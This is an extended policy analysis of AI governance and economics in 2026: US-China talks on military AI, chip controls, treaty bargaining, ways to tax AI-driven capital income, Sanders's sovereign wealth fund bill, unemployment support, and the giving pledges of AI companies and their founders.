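Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate on AI safety and make sure AI always remains under human control. It presents this as Xi's own view, not a joint commitment. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

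The next day Bessent went further, claiming that the presidents had agreed to involve humans in any military decision made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account mentions no such agreement. In the same interview, Bessent also described the agreement more narrowly, as a rule that no major military operation should begin without a human. The narrow version would allow a drone to choose its own targets once the operation had started. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the arrangement would work.

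Neither government has published anything that restricts the training of any model. Xi sounds more open to limits than Trump does, but he risks little by talking this way, and the leading country would lose the most from a slowdown. The two presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Restricting a rival while bargaining with it

The American rule against Chinese use of foreign datacentres took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports a friendly meeting that left the disputes over chips unresolved. Restrictions have not stopped the two governments from talking. But so far they have made only agreements that require them to give up almost nothing, and these are weak evidence that China would accept real limits while the restrictions remained.

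The Cold War offers some encouragement that rivals can agree on limits even while one side withholds technology from the other. Western countries jointly withheld advanced technology from the Soviet bloc for more than four decades, and during that period, in 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences. By then, however, the Soviet Union had roughly as many nuclear weapons as it needed to deter an attack, and it could keep them without Western technology. China, by contrast, wants more compute than it has, and the withheld chips would provide it.

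A cap on training alone would be a poor deal for China. Both countries could build models up to the cap, but the United States has more chips and could run many more copies of them. China would be agreeing to stay behind, and would presumably ask for chips in return. The United States could sell it some on condition that they went to declared sites open to inspectors. This would give China a reason to let inspectors in, and would put more of its compute where they could count it. If China later expelled the inspectors, it would keep the chips, so the United States would be wise to sell them in small batches.

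Chip controls help in a negotiation only if the United States is willing to relax them. Amodei's coalition would do so for any country that met its standards, but those standards include giving up AI-powered repression, which the Chinese government would probably see as a demand to change its political system. A treaty limited to escaped AI and biological weapons would require much less and so has a better chance, but it would not address the repression Amodei fears. Agreeing to keep dangerous models away from terrorists is easier still, because both governments want that whether or not they trust each other.

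### Countries with no frontier developer

Most countries have no company that trains frontier models, yet an AI disaster could kill their citizens too. They also want access to the technology, and China has courted them on that basis. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, and a year later Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. Amodei's coalition would offer poorer countries some of the same benefits, but on terms set by its founders. The US can change such terms quickly, as it did in November for datacentre operators in Southeast Asia.

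These countries have the least to gain from deterrence, because few of them could sabotage a superpower's project and any that hosted its datacentres might become targets. A treaty could offer them more. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them in exchange for a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would pursue disarmament. An AI treaty would probably need a similar exchange, offering access to medicines and safe AI models instead of nuclear technology.

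A few of these countries have bargaining power. Nobody can reliably count the world's AI chips without records from ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan. The Dutch government could ask for a say in the rules in return for its help. Taiwan would find that harder, because Beijing does not recognise its government and would object to its signing a treaty.

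## How could the gains be taxed and shared?

AI systems could put many people out of work even if they follow their owners' instructions and comply with every treaty. Governments would then have more people to support and less wage income to tax. The economy would produce more than before, but much more of the income would go to the owners of chips, datacentres and AI companies.

### From wages to capital

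Economists divide a country's income into labour income, which people earn by working, and capital income, which goes to the owners of machines, buildings, software and companies. Capital's share is now about a third. If a company replaces an employee on $60,000 a year with $10,000 worth of AI, the AI company gets $10,000. The other $50,000 goes to the employer's shareholders, or to its customers if competition forces prices down.

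Most adults can work, but few own much capital. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares inequality in income and in capital ownership using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States, the coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in listed companies.

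Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most a government could raise by taxing wages, as a share of the economy's output:

maximum revenue = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income, 1 − α is labour's share, and ε measures how much less people work when a tax cuts their take-home pay. If ε is 0.5, the ceiling today is half of output. It drops to a quarter once labour's share falls to about 29%. All US taxes together now raise about a quarter of output, so beyond that point even the best-designed tax on wages could not pay for the present government. (An editor's note to Korinek and Lockwood's paper discloses that Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, and that the company had no input into the analysis.)

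Public budgets could come under strain much earlier. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, modelled a modest wave of automation in the European Union, where governments tax labour more heavily than capital. In their model, output rose by 12%, but at unchanged tax rates government deficits widened by nearly 1% of output because tax revenue grew more slowly than the economy. Demand for public services such as health care and education rose by 11.3% as incomes grew, but governments could expand them by only 7.3% without adding to the deficit. If governments instead kept services at their old level, deficits shrank by 1.5% of output.

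The model leaves out unemployment, which would widen the gap. It also assumes that cash benefits grow as fast as the economy, and tying them to prices or wages instead would save enough to close the gap. Even so, the model's result is a problem for Amodei's claim in June that fast growth should create the tax base for shared prosperity. Growth creates that tax base only if governments tax capital or spending more heavily, or let services and benefits fall behind the rest of the economy.

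### Will displaced workers find new jobs?

About 250 years ago, 90% of Americans lived on farms. Machines first made farm workers more productive and later replaced most of them, and people moved to factories and then to offices. Amodei thinks workers are unlikely to adapt this way again, because AI is improving faster than people can retrain and affects many jobs at once. Entry-level work in finance, consulting and law calls for similar abilities, so someone who lost one of these jobs could normally try another, but AI may take all three. Earlier machines also left some tasks to people, such as loading raw materials, whereas AI developers look for what each model can't do and train the next one to do it, often within months. Amodei also thinks AI is overtaking less able workers first, which retraining can do little to change.

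Like Narayanan and Kapoor, many economists expect companies to adopt AI slowly. Growiec and colleagues take the prospect of full automation seriously, but they say AI's economic effects have so far been disappointing outside narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing. Amodei agrees that some industries will take years to adopt AI, which is why he gave a range of one to five years for the loss of half of entry-level white-collar jobs. He expects start-ups to replace companies that adapt too slowly.

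New technology also creates new tasks for people. Amodei argues that AI will learn the new tasks too, but this is convincing only if AI can eventually do almost everything. In Growiec and colleagues' model, if some essential tasks still require people, workers move into them and earn well, and inequality eventually falls back towards its old level. If no such tasks remain, capital's share of income approaches 100%.

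The principle of comparative advantage suggests that people would still have work even if AI were better at everything. The supply of chips would limit how much work AI could do, so it would make sense to use the chips where AI's advantage was greatest and leave other work to people. Amodei replies that if AI were thousands of times more productive than people, the trouble of dealing with them could outweigh anything they produced. Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a living wage. If $2 worth of computing can do an hour of someone's work, no employer will pay that person much more than $2 an hour.

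The evidence up to mid-2026 favoured the economists. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, had reviewed 18 months of the company's research and did not see a significant effect on US employment. Anthropic's policy framework, published a month earlier, cites signs of weaker employment growth among entry-level workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Both findings can be true, since companies can hire fewer beginners without much change in total employment. But both predate the autumn's more capable models, and a company may take a year or more to reorganise around a new model. The absence of mass job losses in July is therefore only weak evidence about 2027.

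### What governments could tax

How a tax affects investment depends largely on whether it falls on normal returns or rents. A normal return is the least an investor will accept for putting money into a project. Anything above that is a rent. If investors need 8% to build a datacentre and it earns 30%, the government could tax most of the remaining 22 percentage points and they would still build it. A tax on the 8% would stop some datacentres from being built.

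| Tax | What it applies to | Who bears it | How people avoid it | Effect on investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive income tax | Wages and other income, at higher rates for higher earners | High earners | Take pay as shares, or leave profits in a company | Small when it falls on wages |
| Capital gains tax | Profit from selling shares and other assets | Mostly wealthy shareholders | Never sell; borrow against the shares | Reduces the reward for saving |
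| Wealth tax | Everything a rich person owns, every year | The very rich | Undervalue private companies; emigrate | Hits normal returns harder than rents |
| Profits tax | AI companies' profits | Mostly shareholders | Book profits in low-tax countries | Small if companies can deduct investment at once |
| Revenue levy | AI companies' sales | Customers and shareholders | Merge with suppliers; relabel products | Hits companies with thin profits hardest |
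| Compute tax | Chips or datacentres | AI companies and their customers | Build abroad | Directly discourages datacentres |
| Usage tax | AI services sold to consumers | Consumers | Run a free model at home | Small if business use is exempt |
| General consumption tax | All consumer spending | Everyone, including the rich when they spend | Untaxed cash sales; shopping abroad | Small |
| Public shareholding | Shares in AI companies | Existing shareholders | Move abroad; stay below the size threshold | Large if investors expect it |

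Korinek and Lockwood favour a general consumption tax while labour's share of income is falling. A steady tax on spending works like a tax on wages combined with a one-off tax on existing wealth, because someone who lives off a fortune pays whenever they spend it. Unlike a tax on investment returns, it also doesn't penalise saving. If savings earn 5% a year, a 40% tax on those earnings cuts the return to 3%, which leaves the saver with about 2% less to spend after one year and 44% less after 30. To raise all its present revenue from consumption, the United States would need a tax of about 37.5% on top of prices.

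Poorer people spend more of their income, so a consumption tax on its own takes a larger share of it. Equal payments to everyone would more than reverse that. Under a 10% tax, someone who spends $20,000 a year pays $2,000 and someone who spends $2 million pays $200,000, but both get the same payment back. Billionaires who spend only a small fraction of their wealth are a harder problem, because they can put off most of the tax for decades while keeping the influence that money brings.

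Growiec and colleagues prefer to tax capital because its ownership is so concentrated. Their framework doesn't model how much such a tax would reduce investment, which is Korinek and Lockwood's main concern. Korinek and Lockwood's own result depends on the assumption that a government can raise consumption taxes as high as it likes. If evasion limits those taxes, they too recommend some tax on capital. They also expect consumption taxes to fail if AI systems come to run most of the economy and put its output into more chips and robots, leaving little human spending to tax. In their simplest model of that economy, the best policy is to tax AI capital at the rate at which people discount the future, around 4% a year. A 4% tax on $100 trillion of AI capital would raise $4 trillion a year.

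Wealth taxes take the smallest share of rents, which can be taxed with the least damage. A 2% annual wealth tax takes 40% of the return on an investment that earns 5%, but only 4% of the return on one that earns 50%. A capital gains tax takes more from the big winners, but in the United States they can postpone it by not selling, and their heirs generally owe nothing on gains made before they inherited. Amodei has suggested a higher capital gains tax, which would cost founders like him a great deal if they sold their shares. He supports progressive taxation but has criticised poorly designed wealth taxes. He warns other billionaires that they will get a bad tax "designed by a mob" if they don't help to design a good one.

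A tax on company profits can spare normal returns if companies can deduct the full cost of an investment immediately. Suppose the rate is 30% and a company invests $100. The deduction saves it $30, so its net cost is $70. If the project pays back $108, the company owes $32.40 and keeps $75.60, which is still an 8% return on its $70. In effect, the government covers 30% of the investment and takes 30% of the proceeds. For this to work with companies that lose money, as OpenAI did in 2025, the government would have to send them refunds, which would be hard to defend in an election.

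### Taxing AI itself

Many of the 2026 proposals would tax the use of AI, according to *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), though reviews by the International Monetary Fund and the Brookings Institution favor broader taxes on capital or consumption. One way to tax AI use is to tax tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues for this tax and proposes a three-stage audit to enforce it.

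A fixed tax per token would soon become too large a share of the price. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year. If prices fall at the same rate, a tax that starts at 1% of the price would reach 10% after one year and 100% after two. The tax would therefore have to be a percentage of the price, like other sales taxes. Korinek and Lockwood would exempt business use, because taxing it makes production less efficient. An employer that replaced its staff with AI would then pay no token tax, although its customers would still pay a consumption tax on what it sold.

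Growiec and colleagues expect a token tax to become less important over time. Software is easy to copy, so they think most of the income will eventually go to the owners of chips and robots. A tax on hardware would stay important for longer, but companies can build datacentres in other countries. Stan (2026), in *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad*, reports that in November President Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that do so. Such a tax could remove one way of avoiding a compute tax, but Trump gave no details. Taxing robots would also require defining them, and *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that sceptics have long doubted whether officials could do this well enough.

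Growiec and colleagues describe another plan, in which governments would cap the production of computing power and robots, auction permits to build them, and share the proceeds as a "Citizen's Dividend". The cap would also slow AI, so the plan suits people who want a slower pace but not those counting on rapid growth. There may also be an economic case for taxing AI more than other machines. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that this becomes worthwhile when office workers start to consider moving into manual jobs.

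Consumption taxes suit countries without a frontier AI developer better than taxes on AI companies' profits. If a French company pays an American one for AI, the profit goes to the United States, and France has little chance of taxing it. In Bastani and colleagues' model, deficits can widen when foreigners own the new capital, even if governments freeze public services. France can still tax what its residents buy, including AI services from abroad.

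### Half of every large AI company

A government could tax AI companies in shares instead of money. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June 2026. According to its summary, every company with at least $200 million a year in AI sales would transfer half of its equity to a public wealth fund as a one-time tax. The bill covers datacentres, computing infrastructure, AI services and advanced robotics. A company with other businesses would have to separate them from its AI business within 90 days. A company that moved abroad would still owe the tax if it kept its management in the United States or kept most of the same shareholders.

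According to the summary, the fund would be worth $7 trillion and pay out 5% a year, or $350 billion, a little over $1,000 for each person in the country. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president from a list supplied by Congress, would vote the fund's shares and could block company decisions they thought hurt the public. Sanders argues that AI companies built their models from humanity's collective knowledge, so the public should own part of the result.

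R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* (2026) argues that AI companies have no profits to share, citing an operating loss at OpenAI of 160% in 2025, and that a tax on their gross receipts would take money they need for research. But the bill uses receipts only to decide which companies are covered. Those companies would pay the tax in shares, so OpenAI would lose no cash, though it would find it harder to raise more. R Street's objection to splitting companies up is stronger, because AI is now part of almost everything that companies such as Tesla and IBM sell, and 90 days is very little time to separate it.

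The tax would probably do the most damage to companies that don't exist yet, because it also applies to new companies once they reach $200 million in sales. Suppose a start-up needs $100 million and has a one-in-ten chance of being worth $1.5 billion, and otherwise fails. Its expected value is $150 million, so investors might fund it. If the government will take half of any success, the expected value to investors falls to $75 million and they won't. Korinek and Lockwood similarly argue that a one-off tax on wealth doesn't harm investment if nobody expected it, but that investors who have seen one will expect another.

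The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* adds that if the companies' value fell, the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government. That is misleading. The government would not owe anyone money, but it would own half the shares, so if their value fell by half, the payments would too.

A public shareholding also creates a conflict of interest. According to Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that the government already taxes, investigates and buys from these companies. If it held shares and could also block dangerous models, it would lose money each time it blocked one. Non-voting shares would limit political interference but not this financial incentive. DeHaven adds that Norway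 and Alaska built their funds from natural resources that their governments already owned or controlled, whereas Sanders would take shares from private owners.

Roll Call (2026) thought the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. Their control ends in January, but President Trump could still veto it. The general idea has wider support. Trump ordered plans for a sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, though without mentioning AI, and OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI. Sanders's summary presents Anthropic as another supporter. The Anthropic page it links to lists sovereign wealth funds, but as an idea for the fastest scenarios, and cautions that the proposals aren't necessarily the company's positions.

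A less disruptive fund would buy shares at market prices with money from ordinary taxes. It would be much smaller at first, but it would not discourage anyone from starting a company. It would also provide insurance, since the shares would gain most in a future where wages and wage taxes collapsed.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic propose

According to Fortune (2026), the economic plan OpenAI published in April 2026 suggests higher taxes on top earners' capital gains, on corporate income and on sustained profits from AI, and perhaps a tax related to automated labour. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* also lists affordable access to AI for everyone and a formal say for workers in how employers use it. Nicastro (2026), in *Sam Altman's (Not So) New Deal for Superintelligent AI*, praises the plan's deregulatory proposals but dismisses its redistributive ones as old ideas that have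 failed.

Anthropic (2026) followed in June with an Economic Policy Framework that ties each measure to the unemployment rate. At about 5%, the framework would set up investment accounts for all Americans and help people change jobs. At about 10%, it would extend unemployment insurance and support rules that slow job losses, as long as they applied equally to every company. At unprecedented levels, it would provide long-term support for people whose work no longer provides an income.

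The official unemployment rate is an imperfect trigger, because it counts only people who are looking for work and misses those who keep their jobs at lower pay. Anthropic also wants governments to watch wages, labour's share of income and the number of people who have left the workforce. Official statistics are too slow and coarse for this, so Anthropic proposes that AI companies, including itself, report how customers use their models and what happens to jobs.

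### Helping people who lose their jobs

A government can expand unemployment insurance faster than it can build a new program. Research on the 2008 recession and the pandemic found that longer benefits helped families keep up essential spending and did little to stop people from looking for work. But many American states still run the system on old computers. During the pandemic they took months to deliver emergency benefits and made billions of dollars in improper payments. States would have to repair those systems before a crisis.

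Wage insurance pays people who lose a job and take one that pays less. For example, if someone goes from $60,000 a year to $45,000, a scheme that covers half of the loss would pay them $7,500 a year for a limited time. Anthropic cites an American study in which such a scheme got people back to work sooner and paid for itself through lower unemployment benefits and higher tax receipts. Studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. Wage insurance also only helps people who can find another job, and its cost would rise steeply if AI pushed down wages across the economy.

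Tax credits for companies that keep and redeploy their staff can save jobs in a short crisis. They can also keep unproductive companies in business, and employers can fraudulently claim them for workers they never meant to dismiss. Evidence on government retraining is mixed, though short courses designed with particular employers have raised participants' incomes significantly. But retraining for a specific job is risky when AI might be able to do the same job within a year.

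Anthropic acknowledges that such measures could do harm if demand for labour fell permanently, because they tie people's income more closely to having a job. It has committed $200 million to a research fund for trials and evaluations of such policies, according to Fortune (2026).

### Basic income and capital accounts

A universal basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, with no work or means test. Growiec and colleagues report that in trials, such payments generally have a small effect on how much people work and improve their well-being and financial security. Finland paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month for two years, and they worked slightly more than a comparison group. In a German trial, people who received €1,200 a month for three years kept working about as much as before. But in a large American trial, people who received $1,000 a month for three years worked one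 to two hours a week less.

These trials show what happens when a few people receive money for a few years in an economy with plenty of jobs. People who know the payments will end have good reason to keep their jobs, and nobody in the trials had to pay higher taxes to fund them. No country has adopted a permanent basic income. The effect on work may matter less in the future Amodei fears, because discouraging work costs the economy little if AI can do the work more cheaply.

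Capital accounts give each person investments instead of an income. The US government has begun to open accounts for newborn children, and Anthropic wants to extend them to young adults, workers in exposed occupations and eventually every adult of working age. Owners could withdraw money to retrain or move. The accounts can now hold only index funds, but Anthropic would let them hold stakes in AI companies too. Owners would then gain more if AI companies prospered and lose more if they failed. The change would also create millions of new investors in companies like Anthropic.

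Growiec and colleagues think broad ownership of capital would reduce inequality more reliably than a basic income. The value of people's stakes would rise automatically with the stock of capital, whereas the rich could lobby to keep a cash payment from growing. They add that people must not be able to sell their stakes, or ownership would soon become concentrated again. That restriction conflicts with Anthropic's plan to let people draw on their accounts when they lose a job. The accounts also grow slowly: at 7% a year, $1,000 becomes about $1,400 in five years, which would be little help to someone whose job disappears within Amodei's timeframe of one to five years. Anthropic admits this, and presents the accounts as a supplement to income support.

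### What a $3 trillion industry could pay for

In January Amodei imagined AI companies, chipmakers and the businesses that build on AI having about $3 trillion in annual revenue and being worth about $30 trillion. A 10% levy on that revenue would raise $300 billion a year, or about $1,100 for each of roughly 270 million American adults. Paying each of them a basic income of $12,000 a year would cost $3.24 trillion, which is more than the industry's revenue.

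The levy would probably raise less than $300 billion. Some of the sales would be to foreign customers, whose governments would want to tax those sales too. The $3 trillion also counts some money more than once. If a chipmaker sells $100 worth of chips to an AI company, which sells $200 worth of AI to an app developer, which sells a $300 product, a 10% levy takes $10, $20 and $30, or 20% of the final price. A single company that did all three jobs would pay only $30, so the levy would reward mergers in an industry that is already concentrated.

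Public ownership would raise more from the same industry. A half stake in companies worth $30 trillion, paying out 5% a year, would yield $750 billion a year, or about $2,800 per adult. Covering this without selling shares would require the companies to pay out half of their revenue in dividends, which few could do while still investing heavily.

The rest would have to come from growth in the wider economy. US output is about $30 trillion a year. If taxes took a quarter of each extra dollar of output, the same share as now, the economy would have to grow by 43% to produce another $3.24 trillion in revenue. If most of the growth went to lightly taxed capital and taxes took only 15%, the economy would have to grow by 72%.

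| Annual growth | Years until new revenue covers the payment, if taxes take 25% of extra output | Years if taxes take 15% | Cost as a share of output after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18 | 27 | 8.9% |
| 10% | 3.8 | 5.7 | 4.2% |
| 20% | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.7% |

On Amodei's growth rates of 10 to 20% a year, the United States could therefore afford the payment within about two to six years. But this assumes that all other government spending stays the same after inflation, which leaves nothing for better public services. It also assumes that the payment stays at $12,000 while the economy doubles repeatedly, so anyone who lived on it would fall further and further behind. If the payment grew in line with the economy, it would cost about 11% of output however fast the economy grew. Total taxes would have to rise from about 25% of output to about 36%, a level that several European countries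 already exceed. Many taxpayers would get much of that increase back through their own payments.

Support for people who have lost their jobs would cost much less. The US workforce is about 170 million, so a rise in unemployment from 5% to 10% would put another 8.5 million people out of work. The $300 billion levy could fund payments of more than $30,000 a year to each of them. If half the workforce lost their jobs, paying them $30,000 each would cost about $2.6 trillion a year, and a levy on AI companies could cover only a small part of it.

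## How much can philanthropy do?

People who have grown rich from AI can give their money away without waiting for Congress to pass, and the president to sign, a levy on AI companies. Amodei thinks they have a duty to do so. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he praises the industrialists Andrew Carnegie and John D. Rockefeller for feeling that society had helped make them rich and that they owed something back. He regrets that many wealthy people in technology now dismiss philanthropy as fraudulent or useless. He replies that the Gates Foundation and PEPFAR have saved tens of millions of lives in poor countries.

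PEPFAR, however, is a publicly funded programme. The US government set it up in 2003 to fight HIV and AIDS abroad, has spent more than $110 billion on it, and credits it with saving about 25 million lives, which is good evidence of what money can do. The Gates Foundation is a better example for Amodei's purpose, although it too has relied on governments. It pledged $750 million to start Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries, and governments have since paid for most of Gavi's work.

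### The case for giving

Donors can act while legislators are still arguing, and they can send money across borders. A tax on American AI companies would mostly benefit American voters, whereas a donor in San Francisco can pay for cash transfers in Malawi. GiveDirectly, a charity that sends unconditional cash to poor households, is already preparing to expand. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the charity has been stockpiling $15 mobile phones, which people need to receive the transfers.

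Donors can also pay for work that is widely useful but unprofitable. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes more than $125 million in grants from the OpenAI Foundation for scientific datasets. One project, OpenADMET, will test whether AI can predict how the body absorbs and distributes a drug. About 90% of drug candidates fail in clinical trials, so better predictions would help the whole industry. But a company that paid for the data would also be helping its competitors.

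The last argument is that giving away a fortune reduces the donor's political power. Amodei fears that extreme fortunes will let a few people dominate politics, and someone who has given away $10 billion can no longer spend it on elections.

### What Anthropic's founders and staff have promised

The table values Anthropic's shares at their November offering price of $83.

| Commitment | Value | What is binding | When money can move | Who decides where it goes |
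|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion | Nothing | Partly from about May 2027, fully by November 2027 | Each founder |
| Staff donations | $20 billion | Gifts already made | Mostly from spring 2027 | Staff |
| Company match for staff donations | $46 billion | The company's written plan | As staff donate | Mostly staff |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Little, since Anthropic owns the fund | No date | Anthropic |
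| OpenAI Foundation | $167 billion at the end of 2025 | Charity law | Now | The foundation's board |

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, reports that they hold about 1.69 billion shares between them, so the pledges are worth

0.8 × 1.69 billion × $83 ≈ $112 billion.

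Sataua's own figure, from October, was $79 billion, based on the price private investors had last paid. The pledges' value rose by $33 billion in less than a month, though no founder promised more, and it could fall as quickly. The founders could also change their minds. In its stock-market filing, quoted in *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), the company calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent and leaves the timing, amounts and recipients open.

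The staff donations are more certain. About half of Anthropic's employees take part in a programme that matches their donations of shares. The company adds three shares for each one donated by a longer-serving employee and one for each donated by a newer employee, so $1 million in shares from a longer-serving employee becomes a $4 million donation. Weinberg notes in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the programme leaves shareholders owning a smaller part of the company.

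Many employees will give through donor-advised funds, which are accounts held by a charity. Donors get a tax deduction when they pay into the account and cannot take the money back, but they can wait years before recommending that it go to a working charity.

Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced a third source of money, a Public Benefit Fund holding 5% of the company's shares. Because the fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, it can make grants to charities or pay particular groups directly, such as workers who have lost their jobs. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. But unlike a charity, the fund has no legal duty to keep its assets for charitable purposes. Until the fund starts giving shares away, Anthropic has in effect reserved them for its own later use.

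### How far the money would go

Anthropic, its founders and its staff have together committed to give about $248 billion. If US unemployment doubled to 10%, 8.5 million people would lose their jobs, and paying each of them $30,000 for one year would cost $255 billion. Spending all of the committed money would not quite cover that year.

The money would make more difference to science. The National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American medical research, spends about $48 billion a year, so $248 billion would cover about five years of its budget. Donors who wanted the money to last might spend 5% of it a year, or about $12 billion, which is equal to a quarter of that budget.

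Turning shares into grants will also take time. The founders' pledges cover 1.35 billion shares, more than the 980 million sold in November in the largest share sale on record. Selling the pledged shares quickly would push down the price and shrink the gifts.

Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates, as Pollard reports, that the leading American AI companies' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. That is about an eighth of the $300 billion a year that a 10% levy might raise from the industry Amodei imagines. The comparison is rough, because Ransohoff was writing about the companies as they stood in May 2026 and Amodei's imagined industry does not exist yet.

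### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, held about $140 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to a further $27 billion at the end of 2025, according to a tax filing described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes The New York Times. These holdings made it the largest US charity by assets. It already owns the shares, so the money does not depend on anyone keeping a promise.

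The OpenAI Foundation has been slow to spend its assets. In 2025 it gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, or 0.02% of its assets at the end of the year, though it acquired most of those assets only in October. It has since approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). American law generally requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets a year. That would be more than $8 billion for the OpenAI Foundation, but the rule does not apply because the law does not class the foundation as private.

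When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it said the foundation would initially commit $25 billion to curing diseases and to AI resilience, meaning technical defences against the risks of AI. It set no deadline. At the pace of the past eight months, the foundation would need about 17 years to approve that much.

The foundation has reasonable excuses for a slow start. Most of its wealth is in shares that are not publicly traded, and in 2026 it was still hiring the people who choose its grants. "Deploying philanthropic capital is hard," Kumar Garg of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches donors with scientific projects, told Pollard. But a 17-year plan is hardly fast enough for people who expect AI to transform the economy within a few years.

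A deeper problem is that the OpenAI Foundation's wealth depends on the company it is supposed to control. If OpenAI delays a model for safety reasons and the company's value falls by 10%, the foundation loses about $17 billion. At the time of the restructuring, most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. The foundation added Paul Christiano, an experienced AI safety researcher, to its board in September 2026, which should help but does not remove the conflict of interest.

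### Paying for safety and for displaced workers

Philanthropists funded AI safety research long before most governments took an interest in it. Coefficient Giving, founded by Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to causes that include AI safety, global health and animal welfare. Outside evaluation of AI companies particularly needs philanthropic money, because evaluators that refuse payment from the companies they examine must find other funding. METR, for example, took no payment for its study of Anthropic.

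That independence will be harder to protect as more of the donors' wealth comes from AI. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, though he and Tuna moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. If Anthropic's staff become the largest donors to AI safety, researchers may hesitate to publish findings that hurt Anthropic's share price. Donors could reduce this pressure by paying into a common fund and letting people with no stake in any AI company choose the grants. A government could also charge all frontier developers a fee and use the money to pay evaluators.

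Gifts of shares are also poor insurance against an AI disaster, because the shares would probably crash just when the money was most needed. Like the shares in a public wealth fund, they are much better insurance against job losses.

So far, donors have given little directly to displaced workers. The $200 million Anthropic has committed to research on AI and jobs would be about $24 for each of the 8.5 million people in the unemployment example. That money can pay for good trials of wage insurance or retraining, but governments would have to pay for the schemes themselves.

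Some corporate giving also looks like marketing. Anthropic's $150 million Claude Corps places early-career workers in non-profits to help them use AI, and Fortune reports that the programme gives at least 400 host organisations $10,000 each plus free Claude credits. The OpenAI Foundation avoided this in its People-First AI Fund. The foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 American non-profits, which may use any company's AI or none.

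### Promising before the profits arrive

*The Windfall Clause* (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI developers sign a binding promise in advance to give away part of any extreme profits, because a company might agree now to share profits it doesn't expect to make, but refuse once it is making them. The paper measured profits against world output, so that the promise would apply only to a company richer than any in history, and suggested rates that rise in steps, as income tax rates do.

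Suppose a company owes nothing on annual profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, and 20% on profits between 1% and 10%. World output is roughly $120 trillion, so the steps come at $120 billion and $1.2 trillion. A company with $3 trillion in profits would owe

1% × $1.08 trillion + 20% × $1.8 trillion ≈ $371 billion

a year. A company with $1 trillion in profits would owe only about $9 billion. On this schedule, the clause would raise almost nothing even from the $3 trillion industry that Amodei describes, since that figure is the revenue of many companies combined. It is insurance against a future in which one developer captures a large part of the world economy.

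A windfall clause would be a contract, perhaps with a charitable trust that would distribute the money. American company directors must generally serve their shareholders, but courts give them wide discretion to make donations that could plausibly benefit the company. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the clause qualifies because it could win the company goodwill from governments, customers and staff at little expected cost.

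Enforcing such a contract would be much harder than signing it. A company could keep its profits low by spending everything on more chips, or move its best models to a subsidiary that hadn't signed it. The trust could agree to weaken the contract, particularly if the company chose the trustees. Giving the trust shares from the beginning would avoid disputes over what counts as profit, but a company that earned several per cent of world output might still be able to defy a court.

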